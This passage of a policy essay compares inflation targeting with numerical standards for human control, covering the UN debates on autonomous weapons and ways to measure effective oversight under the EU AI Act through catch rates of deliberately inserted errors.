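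It is less clear that the target reduced the output lost in bringing inflation down. Brash believes it did but admits that this is unproven. A study by the economist Guy Debelle found that New Zealand and Australia lost similar amounts of output for each point of inflation they removed, although Australia had no target at the time. The comparison isn't decisive, because New Zealand had the worse record and its new sales tax had kept expected inflation high. There is better evidence that a target helps to keep inflation low afterwards. Works in Progress cites a Dallas Federal Reserve paper which found that when prices jumped, expected inflation in countries with a target rose much less than it had before they adopted one, and much less than in countries without one.

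### How the ceiling became the midpoint

Canada set the next target in February 1991, when its government and central bank announced that they would reduce inflation from 6.2 percent to between 1 and 3 percent by 1995. Other central bankers thought the Bank of Canada was risking its reputation on a target it would probably miss. A recession helped bring inflation down to 1.5 percent by 1992.

The United Kingdom, Sweden and Finland adopted targets in 1992 and 1993, soon after they had to abandon fixed exchange rates and needed another guide for policy. Australia also adopted one in 1993. It is hard to know how much New Zealand influenced these decisions. Mervyn King, then chief economist at the Bank of England, said that conversations with New Zealand's officials had influenced the idea but that the British had worked out the details themselves.

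These countries did not all choose 2 percent. Sherwin's 1999 list gives 2 percent for Canada, Finland, Spain and Sweden, but 2.5 percent for the UK and an average of 2 to 3 percent for Australia. New Zealand's own target was lower and moved up in stages, as McDermott and Williams (2018), in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, show:

| Year of agreement | Target range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0–2% | 1% |
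| 1996 | 0–3% | 1.5% |
| 2002 | 1–3% | 2% |
| 2012 | 1–3%, with a focus on the midpoint | 2% |

Douglas later told Reuters, "I just announced it was gonna be 2%, and it sort of stuck." But 2 percent was originally the top of New Zealand's target range. It became the middle of the range 14 years after his earlier interview, by which time several other countries were already using it.

The 2002 change was a response to politicians and industry representatives who thought a low target was holding back growth. McDermott and Williams, of the Reserve Bank, report that the bank had found no clear evidence that inflation of 2 percent would be better or worse for growth than 1.5 percent. By the time the US Federal Reserve formally adopted 2 percent in 2012, the number was already an international norm.

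### Do the later arguments lead to 2 percent?

Economists now defend 2 percent mainly by arguing that it allows for measurement error, leaves room to cut interest rates and keeps expectations steady. Measurement error alone would justify a lower target. If the price index overstates inflation by 0.75 to 1 percentage point, prices are already stable when measured inflation is about 1 percent.

The argument about interest rates supports a higher one. In normal times, the interest rate is roughly

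*i* = *r* + *π*,

where *r* is the return that lenders want after inflation and *π* is the inflation they expect. If *r* is 1 percent and people expect inflation of 2 percent, the normal interest rate is 3 percent. Central banks can't cut rates far below zero, because savers would hold cash instead, so they can cut by only about 3 points in a recession. A 4 percent target would give them about 5 points. New Zealand cut its rate by 5.75 points between June 2008 and June 2009, during the global financial crisis, which it could not have done from a starting point of 3 percent.

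One reason to keep the 2 percent target is that people already believe in it, which keeps their expectations of inflation steady. The same reason would apply to 3 percent if central banks had chosen that in the 1990s.

Together, these arguments make a low, positive target reasonable, but they don't show that 2 percent is better than 1.5 or 3. Few defenders of 2 percent could pass the reversal test by explaining why a slightly higher or lower target would be worse. Arthur Grimes, who helped design New Zealand's policy, told Reuters that he would rather aim for zero. The better defence of 2 percent is that changing it would be disruptive, which Bostrom and Ord accept as a possible reason for keeping things as they are.

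### Should central banks raise the target?

Supporters of a higher target say it would give central banks more room to cut interest rates. They also want to avoid the unemployment that central banks may cause by forcing inflation down from 3 or 4 percent to 2. Reuters reported in 2023 that most of the debate over changing the target was about raising it to avoid this unemployment.

Their opponents reply that changing the target would make it less credible. If a government raises it because 2 percent has become hard to reach, people may expect it to do so again and will have less reason to base wages and prices on the new number. McDermott and Williams say that New Zealand's frequent changes could have undermined public faith in the target, although they consider those changes appropriate. They also cite research showing that long-run inflation expectations rose immediately after New Zealand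 raised its target in 2002.

That finding is weaker evidence against a higher target than it may seem, because expectations are supposed to rise with the target. If they didn't, there would be no extra room to cut interest rates. Raising the target would have damaged credibility if expectations had risen by much more than the target, or if people had begun to disagree more about future inflation.

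Central banks have usually kept their target number but become more flexible about when they must meet it. New Zealand's first agreement required the minister and the governor to renegotiate after a large shock, such as a jump in oil prices. They soon found this impractical and listed permitted exceptions instead. Since 2002, the target has applied to average inflation over the medium term. New Zealand's central bank could therefore start cutting interest rates in 2008 even though oil prices were holding inflation well above the target range. Longer-term inflation expectations stayed within the range.

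Recent reviews have also kept 2 percent. Canada's government and central bank renewed the target in November 2026 for another five years, even though inflation had reached 3.1 percent in September. The Canadian Press' *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (2026) reports that officials expect the target to remain a useful guide as AI and an ageing population change the economy. A consultation found strong support for it, according to The Canadian Press' *Public support is strong for 2% inflation target, Bank of Canada says* (2026).

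The European Central Bank kept its 2 percent target in its 2025 review. Until 2021 it had aimed for slightly less. The Federal Reserve also kept its 2 percent target in 2025, but dropped its policy of making up for periods of low inflation by allowing higher inflation later. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in August 2026 that he remained committed to 2 percent (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Warsh says US Fed has 'work to do' if inflation remains stubborn*).

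Inflation in New Zealand is again above 2 percent. Xinhua's *New Zealand central bank outlines inflation outlook amid uneven recovery* (2026) quotes the governor as aiming to return it to 2 percent over the medium term. Politicians there are arguing about whether the bank should also pursue employment. One government added employment to the bank's objectives after 2018, and a later one removed it. The Labour Party now promises to restore it, according to interest.co.nz's *Labour promises return to dual RBNZ monetary policy mandate*.

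### Could a number do the same for human control?

A target for human control could also be useful before anyone can prove that it is the best one. If parliament told the benefits agency that officials must independently judge 80 percent of claims, and everyone expected the rule to last, software companies would have a reason to design products that help officials examine claims. Managers would keep training staff to judge claims themselves, and new officials would learn the skill because they expected to need it. These investments would make the target easier to meet, whether or not 80 percent is better than 75.

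But New Zealand's unions restrained their wage demands because the bank could raise interest rates if they didn't. A firm has no similar reason to keep people in charge just because a government has announced a number. A firm that ignores the target while its rivals comply may gain an advantage by automating more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to drive the loss of human influence, so a target would need penalties or other enforcement.

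Inflation is also much easier to measure. Statisticians regularly publish a consumer price index, and New Zealand's officials were arguing about an error of roughly one point. The benefits agency's figure could change by far more if its auditors adopted a different definition of independent judgement. Nobody has an agreed index of human influence for a whole society. Even with inflation, the Reserve Bank ran into trouble when it began to calculate a version that left out certain shocks, because critics could suspect it of adjusting the figure used to judge its governor.

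Central banks also have a tool that they know moves inflation in the right direction. Brash admits that in the early years the bank had no evidence of how much a change in interest rates would affect inflation in New Zealand, but it could tighten policy, watch the result and tighten again. An agency that hires more officials can't be sure that this will even increase human control, because the new officials might examine more claims or just sign the software's recommendations faster.

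If the agency targeted something it can control more easily, such as the share of files that officials open, it could meet the target without achieving its goal. Central banks tried a similar approach before they targeted inflation. From 1975 to 1982, Canada aimed for a certain growth in the money supply, which its central bank could influence more directly than prices. It largely met those targets, yet inflation averaged 8 percent.

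## What does "meaningful human control" require?

When Canada's central bank had a money-supply target, it could hit the number without achieving its goal. "Meaningful human control", the best-known standard for control over weapons, sets a goal but no numerical target.

The phrase became known through Article 36, a British campaign group. In 2013 the British government was promising that weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, published that year, the group replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what counted as control. It called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

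Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the reasoning in a 2016 paper for the group. Most people would reject a weapon that used force with no human control. But someone who presses a fire button because a computer signals them to, without understanding the situation, doesn't have real control either. The minimum must therefore be more than pressing the button, but the argument doesn't establish how much more. Meaningful human control is a target, since people have said weapons should meet it, but nobody can calculate a distance to it without a value for *t*.

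### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what the phrase means in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility, on which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they can call their own. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

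- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what the system can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

A case from the invasion of Iraq shows how demanding this is. In March 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile flying straight at the battery. The system queried the jet electronically to identify it and got no answer. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

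The people who deployed the Patriot wanted it to stop enemy missiles and spare friendly aircraft. But its criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were generic, based on many models from around the world, and a friendly jet could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been tighter and fitted to the threat from Iraq. The system failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond to the difference between an enemy missile and a friendly jet.

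The tracing condition is harder to judge. The soldiers were fully trained and followed their rules, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms, so they may not have understood how the system could be wrong. If a commander or designer knew that the criteria could match friendly jets and accepted the risk, the action can be traced to that person. If nobody understood this, the condition is not met, even though a human fired the missile.

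A rule that required only human approval would have been satisfied, yet a fully automatic battery with better criteria might have spared the jet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows for this, because a system can track human reasons without anyone intervening at the last moment. That makes the account more useful than counting the people involved, but someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant. A commander may want to destroy a target when the law requires restraint. Like the WHO's growth standard, the tracking condition depends on a value judgement that cannot be settled by measuring the system.

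### Judgement, control or care

US policy avoids the word "control". Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The update kept this phrase and mostly changed the procedure for approving weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on a West Point website, explains that commanders and operators must be able to understand the system, intervene in it and override it when necessary. The appropriate level varies by system and mission. A defence against incoming drones may need less human input at the time of use than a loitering munition that circles over a city in search of a target.

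Since 2017, a group of government experts has discussed such wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In March 2026, the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan's delegate answered this kind of proposal at a later session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate said that care is a standard of conduct while capacity is an ability to act, and that a diligent commander could show enough care "whatever the system was capable of doing". The Patriot crew might have met a standard of care in this way.

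The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, told the same session that those laws require people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them, but don't necessarily require direct control of the weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that has carried soldiers is a riskier target, because it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

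The experts' own draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed five kinds of measure:

1. a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
2. limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
3. no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention
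4. a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
5. a defined perimeter, and only military objects as targets

In September 2026 delegates argued over whether to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel preferred the new order because the old one suggested that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. The United Kingdom said human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Pakistan objected that if "human" describes only the judgement, readers may conclude that a machine can control itself. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise urged states to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgment".

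The dispute over grammar reflected a practical disagreement. One proposal required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the proposal didn't require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the system whenever the law requires one. This is a reasonable answer, but it still implies that people shouldn't use a system when the law requires a new judgement and nobody has time to make one.

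### What states decided in 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus in September, using the new word order, "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the report's statement that people's judgement and control are necessary to comply with the law, but called the report "significantly watered down". States had removed references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, as well as the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. By then 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

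A majority was not enough because the convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before the Review Conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the proposal. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the conference left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

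The day before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a separate understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who had met in Shenzhen. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that Bessent counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by superintelligence (the Trump administration's term for advanced AI), and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

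Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. According to Faisal, Bessent described it in an interview with CNBC. By contrast, the White House's written summary of a 2024 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi recorded a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

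| Text | Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | "meaningful human control" | Individual attacks |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The use of force |
| UN experts' draft, December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The use and effects of the weapon |
| UN experts' report, September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Compliance with the law in armed conflict |
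| Bessent's account, November 2026 | humans "always be involved" | Military decisions made by AI |

None of these texts defines control by a past level. Norway's delegate said that people now delegate to machines tasks they previously had to do themselves, and that this risks diminishing the human role, but the wording Norway proposed specifies what people must be able to do now. The ICRC calls the draft a "baseline", meaning a minimum that states should not weaken. Past levels of control would also be a poor guide for weapons, because some old weapons involve very little control. A landmine, for example, explodes under whoever steps on it, without anyone deciding at that moment whether it should.

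### Can the standard be scored?

The simplest score is pass or fail. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes an earlier UN draft that took this form and would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. A government could count how many of its weapons pass and aim for all of them to pass. A good record on one weapon then couldn't make up for a failure on another, but the score would hide gradual change. If operators once had ten minutes to assess a target and now have two, the weapon might have passed then and still pass now. Without an agreed threshold, two governments could also give the same weapon different results.

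Engineers have used graded scales for much longer. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, described ten levels of automation. In the simplified version that researchers usually cite, they are:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
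4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

A rule can use such a scale to set a minimum of human control, for example "no attack above level 5". The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a five-level version for weapons, which runs from a person who deliberates about a target before any attack to a program that attacks without human involvement. Sharkey rejected even the middle level, where the program selects a target and a person approves it, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestions.

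That objection exposes the scales' main weakness, which is that they describe how a system divides the work but not how well people do their part. The invented benefits agency is at level 5 because software recommends a decision and an official must approve it. It would stay there even if the share of claims that officials judge independently fell from 60 percent to zero.

A single level of automation can also hide differences within a system. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The Patriot crew approved the launch, but the computer had already done most of the analysis by labelling the jet a missile. A separate grade for analysis would have drawn attention to the function that failed.

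The levels also don't allow much arithmetic, because they have an order but no fixed spacing. Moving from level 4 to 5 may matter far less than moving from 5 to 6, where silence starts to count as consent. An average of 5 across two weapons could describe two systems that wait for approval, or one that offers no help and one that acts without being asked to explain itself.

A list of conditions is easier to check, but if the conditions are scored and added up, meeting some can make up for failing another, as in the SDG Index. Suppose a ministry gives a drone 25 points for each of the first four measures in the 2025 draft that it meets. A drone that nobody can deactivate and that can't disable itself could still score 75, and so could one that its crew can switch off but whose attacks nobody has checked against the law. The ICRC considers all the measures necessary, so both drones would fail.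 Israel and Canada read the list as measures that states can choose from according to the circumstances, so either drone might pass. Whether 75 is a passing score therefore depends on a legal dispute, which the ministry can't settle by measuring more carefully.

Some of the conditions could be expressed as numbers. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time for an autonomous weapon's operation. Norway wanted to keep the limit on the number of engagements, after which someone would have to reauthorise the weapon. For example, a ministry could allow a certain drone to make two attacks within 30 minutes and 4 square kilometres before a person must reauthorise it. The limits would differ between a drone at sea and one over a city, but in each case inspectors could use mission records to measure how far practice was from the target.

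Measuring tracking and tracing would require tests instead of records. For tracking, an air force could replay the radar tracks of friendly aircraft to a system like the Patriot and count how many it labels as missiles. For tracing, it could show commanders a set of situations, ask what the system would do in each, and compare their answers with what it does. Neither result would show that a commander accepts responsibility, but a commander who can't predict the system better than chance doesn't understand it. These tests would come closer to measuring whether control is meaningful than a level on a scale does, as long as they include situations in which the system is likely to be wrong.

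### Did vagueness help?

Vague wording let states with very different aims agree on something. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN group, presented its report to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. In the UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he calls the report the result of negotiation and compromise and says it reflects no delegation's preferred outcome. The laws of war already rely on words without numbers. Commanders must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and no treaty sets a permitted number of deaths. The United States argues that no single threshold could suit every system, mission and threat. This is right about a single number, since missile defence allows seconds for a decision and a slow patrol at sea may allow hours, but it's a weaker argument against setting different numbers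 for different weapons.

The other view is that states agreed only on wording. Just before states adopted the report, Turkey said for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia says that human control is important but that each state should decide its form. Austria wants humans always to remain in control and warns that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. All three accepted the same report, a result the consensus rule encourages because, as Just Security explains, provisions that any state rejects tend to drop out of the final text.

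Vagueness also makes it easier to claim compliance. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes China's approach as a rhetorical commitment to human control that leaves ample room for interpretation. *Human Responsibility Retained* similarly warns that the "appropriate" judgement in the US standard can become a formality in a long war, as when Israeli operators in Gaza reportedly approved targets in about twenty seconds each. Its recommendations include minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

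One way to judge between these views is to ask whether a phrase would stop any weapon that a government wants to use. It is hard to name one that "control and human judgment" would stop on its own, given how Turkey and Russia read it. By contrast, Israel objected to the third measure in the list, which would require human authorisation whenever a system changes its mission, because lawful updates might happen during an operation without a person's involvement. A government has little reason to object to a clause that would never restrict it, so the objection is evidence that this measure would restrict at least some governments.

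The vague phrase helped keep states talking, and it does little harm as a heading for specific measures. It becomes a problem when states keep the phrase by giving up the measures. In the September negotiations, removing the requirement that weapons be predictable probably did more harm than changing the order of the words, because nobody can take informed responsibility for a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict.

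## How could the EU AI Act's oversight duty become a measurable level?

The weapons texts are mostly political wording, but the EU AI Act is binding law. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen" while in use. The article sets no level at which oversight counts as effective. A standards body, a regulator or an agency could set one by testing how many of a system's mistakes the overseers catch.

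### What do Articles 14 and 26 require?

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. In the invented example, the benefits agency is the deployer.

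The table lists the five abilities that overseers need under the European Commission's text of Article 14, with a way the agency could test each one. The law doesn't require these tests.

| Clause | What the person must be able to do | A possible test at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Can officials predict which claims the software handles badly? |
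| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Do they judge the same file differently when the software recommends refusal? |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Can they explain what a risk score of 70 means? |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Do they overturn recommendations that are wrong? |
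| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Can they stop the software without delaying payments that are due? |

The provider has to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which is different from showing that people use them well. An override button satisfies the wording of the fourth clause even if no official presses it. The automation bias clause is even harder to enforce, because an official can know about the bias and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss this difficulty and note that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

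Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

How much the rule helps depends on how independent the two people's mistakes are. If each person catches 80 percent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent of them (0.2 × 0.2). If the same blurred photograph misleads them both, the second person adds very little.

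Article 26 covers the deployer. VDE, a German technology association, lists the deployer's main duties: to follow the provider's instructions, carry out the oversight measures, ensure that the input data are relevant and representative, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. The deployer must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 sets no level for these duties either. Even if the provider designed its software well, the agency could still give its officials four minutes per claim.

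### Who could define the level, and by when?

Most of the AI Act has applied since August 2026, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They will apply to a list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the list includes some systems that control access to essential public services, so it would cover software like the agency's.

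Both dates are later than the EU originally planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected partly to late technical standards. Authorities presume that a system complies with the law if it meets a standard published in the EU's Official Journal, so if such a standard set a minimum level, most companies would probably aim for it.

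The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

The draft prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency. The version in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May, covers only logging. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which Germany's standards body published in August and took comments on until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

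The contents list from DIN includes clauses on reaction time, overload, situations in which nobody can intervene in real time, and the independence of the people who check biometric matches. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias. A minimum level of performance would fit naturally there, but no heading mentions one. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the comment stage goes well, and to deal with the comments in the next edition. If they do this with prEN 18229-3, anyone who asked for a minimum level will have to wait for the second edition.

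Official guidance has not set a level so far. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves the requirements to later guidelines. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), goes through Article 14 clause by clause. In one example, about software that grants aid to families, it recommends that an official validate each proposed amount before it takes effect and that the system record both the proposal and the official's final decision. The guide also proposes a test with deliberate errors but gives no pass mark.

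### Checklists or experiments?

Someone also has to check whether a particular system complies, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this.

An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This costs little, and auditors already work this way in other fields. But an agency could tick every box and still have officials who miss most of the software's mistakes. The list would also never be complete, because someone could always add another requirement, such as a new skill for the overseer or a maximum shift length. And it is unclear how often the auditor should come back.

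The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and make the right corrections. The agency could also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a recommendation, and keep the one that helps officials more. Experiments provide evidence that oversight works, but they are expensive and need people trained in psychology or a similar field. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and a software update or new staff can make them outdated.

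Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, because a team can tick the box for training even if nobody learned anything. For decisions that can seriously harm someone, it would be safer to always require the experiment and use the checklist to work out why a team did badly.

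Without a testable standard, small companies can't tell whether they comply, and some may avoid AI for that reason. Almost any arrangement could also count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

The Dagstuhl framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, helps to decide what an experiment should measure. Its test of oversight is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and it describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People can take over when the system fails (handover), find and correct bad outputs (error detection), or work with the system to do better than either would alone (synergy).

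The framework includes a template for describing who monitors what and who may intervene. Its developers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other, which could also happen under the two-person rule. But a completed template only describes oversight, and the researchers acknowledge that compliance criteria are hard to put into practice. Error detection is probably the easiest of the three aims to quantify.

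### Building a level for the benefits agency

The agency would first name a specific harm, because officials may be good at spotting one kind of mistake and bad at another. Suppose it chooses wrongful refusals of disability benefit. The software recommends 10,000 refusals a year, and 500 of them are wrong.

It then needs a measure. The review rate, the share of automated decisions that a person looks at before they take effect, doesn't show whether the review achieved anything, and staff can raise it by opening files without reading them. The override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the person changes or rejects, is ambiguous. An official who corrected all 500 wrong refusals and nothing else would have an override rate of 5 percent, and so would one who missed every mistake and overturned 500 correct refusals. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects,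 distinguishes the two officials.

In ordinary work nobody can calculate the catch rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the officials missed. Appeals reveal some of them, but many claimants never appeal. The solution is to insert errors on purpose, which AESIA calls a "forced error" mode. In its example, the software proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and give the right range.

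The agency could test its officials by recommending refusal on old claims where a panel of senior officials has confirmed that the claimant was entitled to the benefit. The errors should resemble the ones the software makes. Officials will easily spot a refusal addressed to the wrong person, but they may miss one based on averaged wages, the problem behind most of the reversals in Michigan. A test full of obvious errors would produce a high catch rate but would be a poor measure of how safe claimants are.

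The errors should also be about as rare as in real life, since people who expect a trick look harder. If 5 percent of files contain an error, a separate test with 400 errors needs 8,000 files. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes 2,000 hours, more than most officials work in a year.

Slipping the 400 files into the normal workload would take much less time, only 100 extra hours. It would also raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5 percent to about 9, so officials might become slightly more alert than usual. Airports do something similar when their X-ray machines add images of fake weapons to scans of real luggage. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. Using only closed claims and removing the test files before any letters go out could address this risk.

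Next, someone has to set the minimum catch rate, because the test can't show how many missed errors are tolerable. At a rate of 80 percent, officials would correct 400 of the 500 wrong refusals and miss 100. At 90 percent, they would miss 50.

It matters whether the minimum applies to the catch rate or to the harm. Suppose the software improves and makes only 250 wrong refusals, while the officials get worse and catch only 60 percent of them. They would still miss 100, so a limit on harm would show no change, even though their catch rate had fallen 20 points below the target. Article 14 is about reducing risk, so either kind of minimum might satisfy it. People who worry about gradual disempowerment have reason to prefer the catch rate, because it shows whether humans could still correct the system if it got worse again.

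### How many errors does the test need?

Suppose the minimum is 80 percent and officials catch 85 of 100 inserted errors. This looks like a pass, but another 100 errors might have given 79 or 90. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated tests. If officials catch a share *p* of *n* inserted errors, one common formula, the Wilson interval, is

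( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

with *z* = 1.96. The table applies it to five possible results.

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Against a minimum of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 77–91% | Compliance not shown |
| 340 of 400 | 85% | 81–88% | Compliance shown |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% | Compliance shown |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66–82% | Breach not shown |
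| 300 of 400 | 75% | 71–79% | Breach shown |

Four times as many errors make the interval about half as wide. With 100 errors, any result from 73 to 87 is too uncertain to show whether the agency complies, so the rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof. An agency that scores 85 out of 100 fails if it must show that it complies, but even a score of 75 passes if the regulator must show a breach.

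The formula also assumes that each error has the same, independent chance of being caught, which is doubtful when a few officials do all the reviewing. Suppose ten officials each see 40 inserted errors. Nine of them catch 36 each and the tenth catches 16. Together they catch 340 of 400, a clear pass, even though the tenth official misses 60 percent. The agency should therefore look at individual results too, although 40 errors are too few to judge anyone whose score is close to 80 percent.

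### False alarms and late corrections

An official who overturned every refusal would have a catch rate of 100 percent, so a test also needs a limit on false alarms, the correct recommendations that officials reject. The Dagstuhl researchers treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must tell real warning signs from noise. Someone who becomes more suspicious without becoming more skilled will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

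At the agency, 9,500 of the 10,000 recommended refusals are correct. If officials catch 80 percent of the wrong ones but also overturn 10 percent of the correct ones, they miss 100 errors and create 950 new ones. That makes 1,050 errors, compared with 500 from the software alone. If officials overturned only 2 percent of the correct refusals, they would create 190 new errors, and the total would fall to 290, fewer than the software makes alone.

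This simple count treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Refusing a sick person may be much worse than paying someone who isn't entitled, so the agency could reasonably accept more false alarms. It would have to set the limit before the test, because afterwards it could choose whatever limit its officials happened to meet.

A correction also has to come in time. The agency could count an error as caught only if the official corrects it before the refusal letter goes out, since the claimant may otherwise go a month without money. An insulin pump allows less time, and the Patriot crew had about a minute, so a test that gave them an hour would have measured a different skill. Officials should likewise take the test under their normal workload, especially if the agency rewards them for working fast. If nobody can react in time, a high catch rate doesn't protect anyone, and the provider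 has to build limits into the system.

### Who pays for the tests?

AESIA has the provider build the forced-error mode and the deployer run the tests. Preparing the files would probably take the most time. If two senior officials each spend half an hour confirming the right answer for each of 400 claims, that takes 400 hours, on top of the 100 hours of reviewing. The agency's officials spend about 2,500 hours a year on recommended refusals, so the test's 500 hours would add a fifth to that. Agencies with the same software could share the files, as long as officials didn't learn to recognise them.

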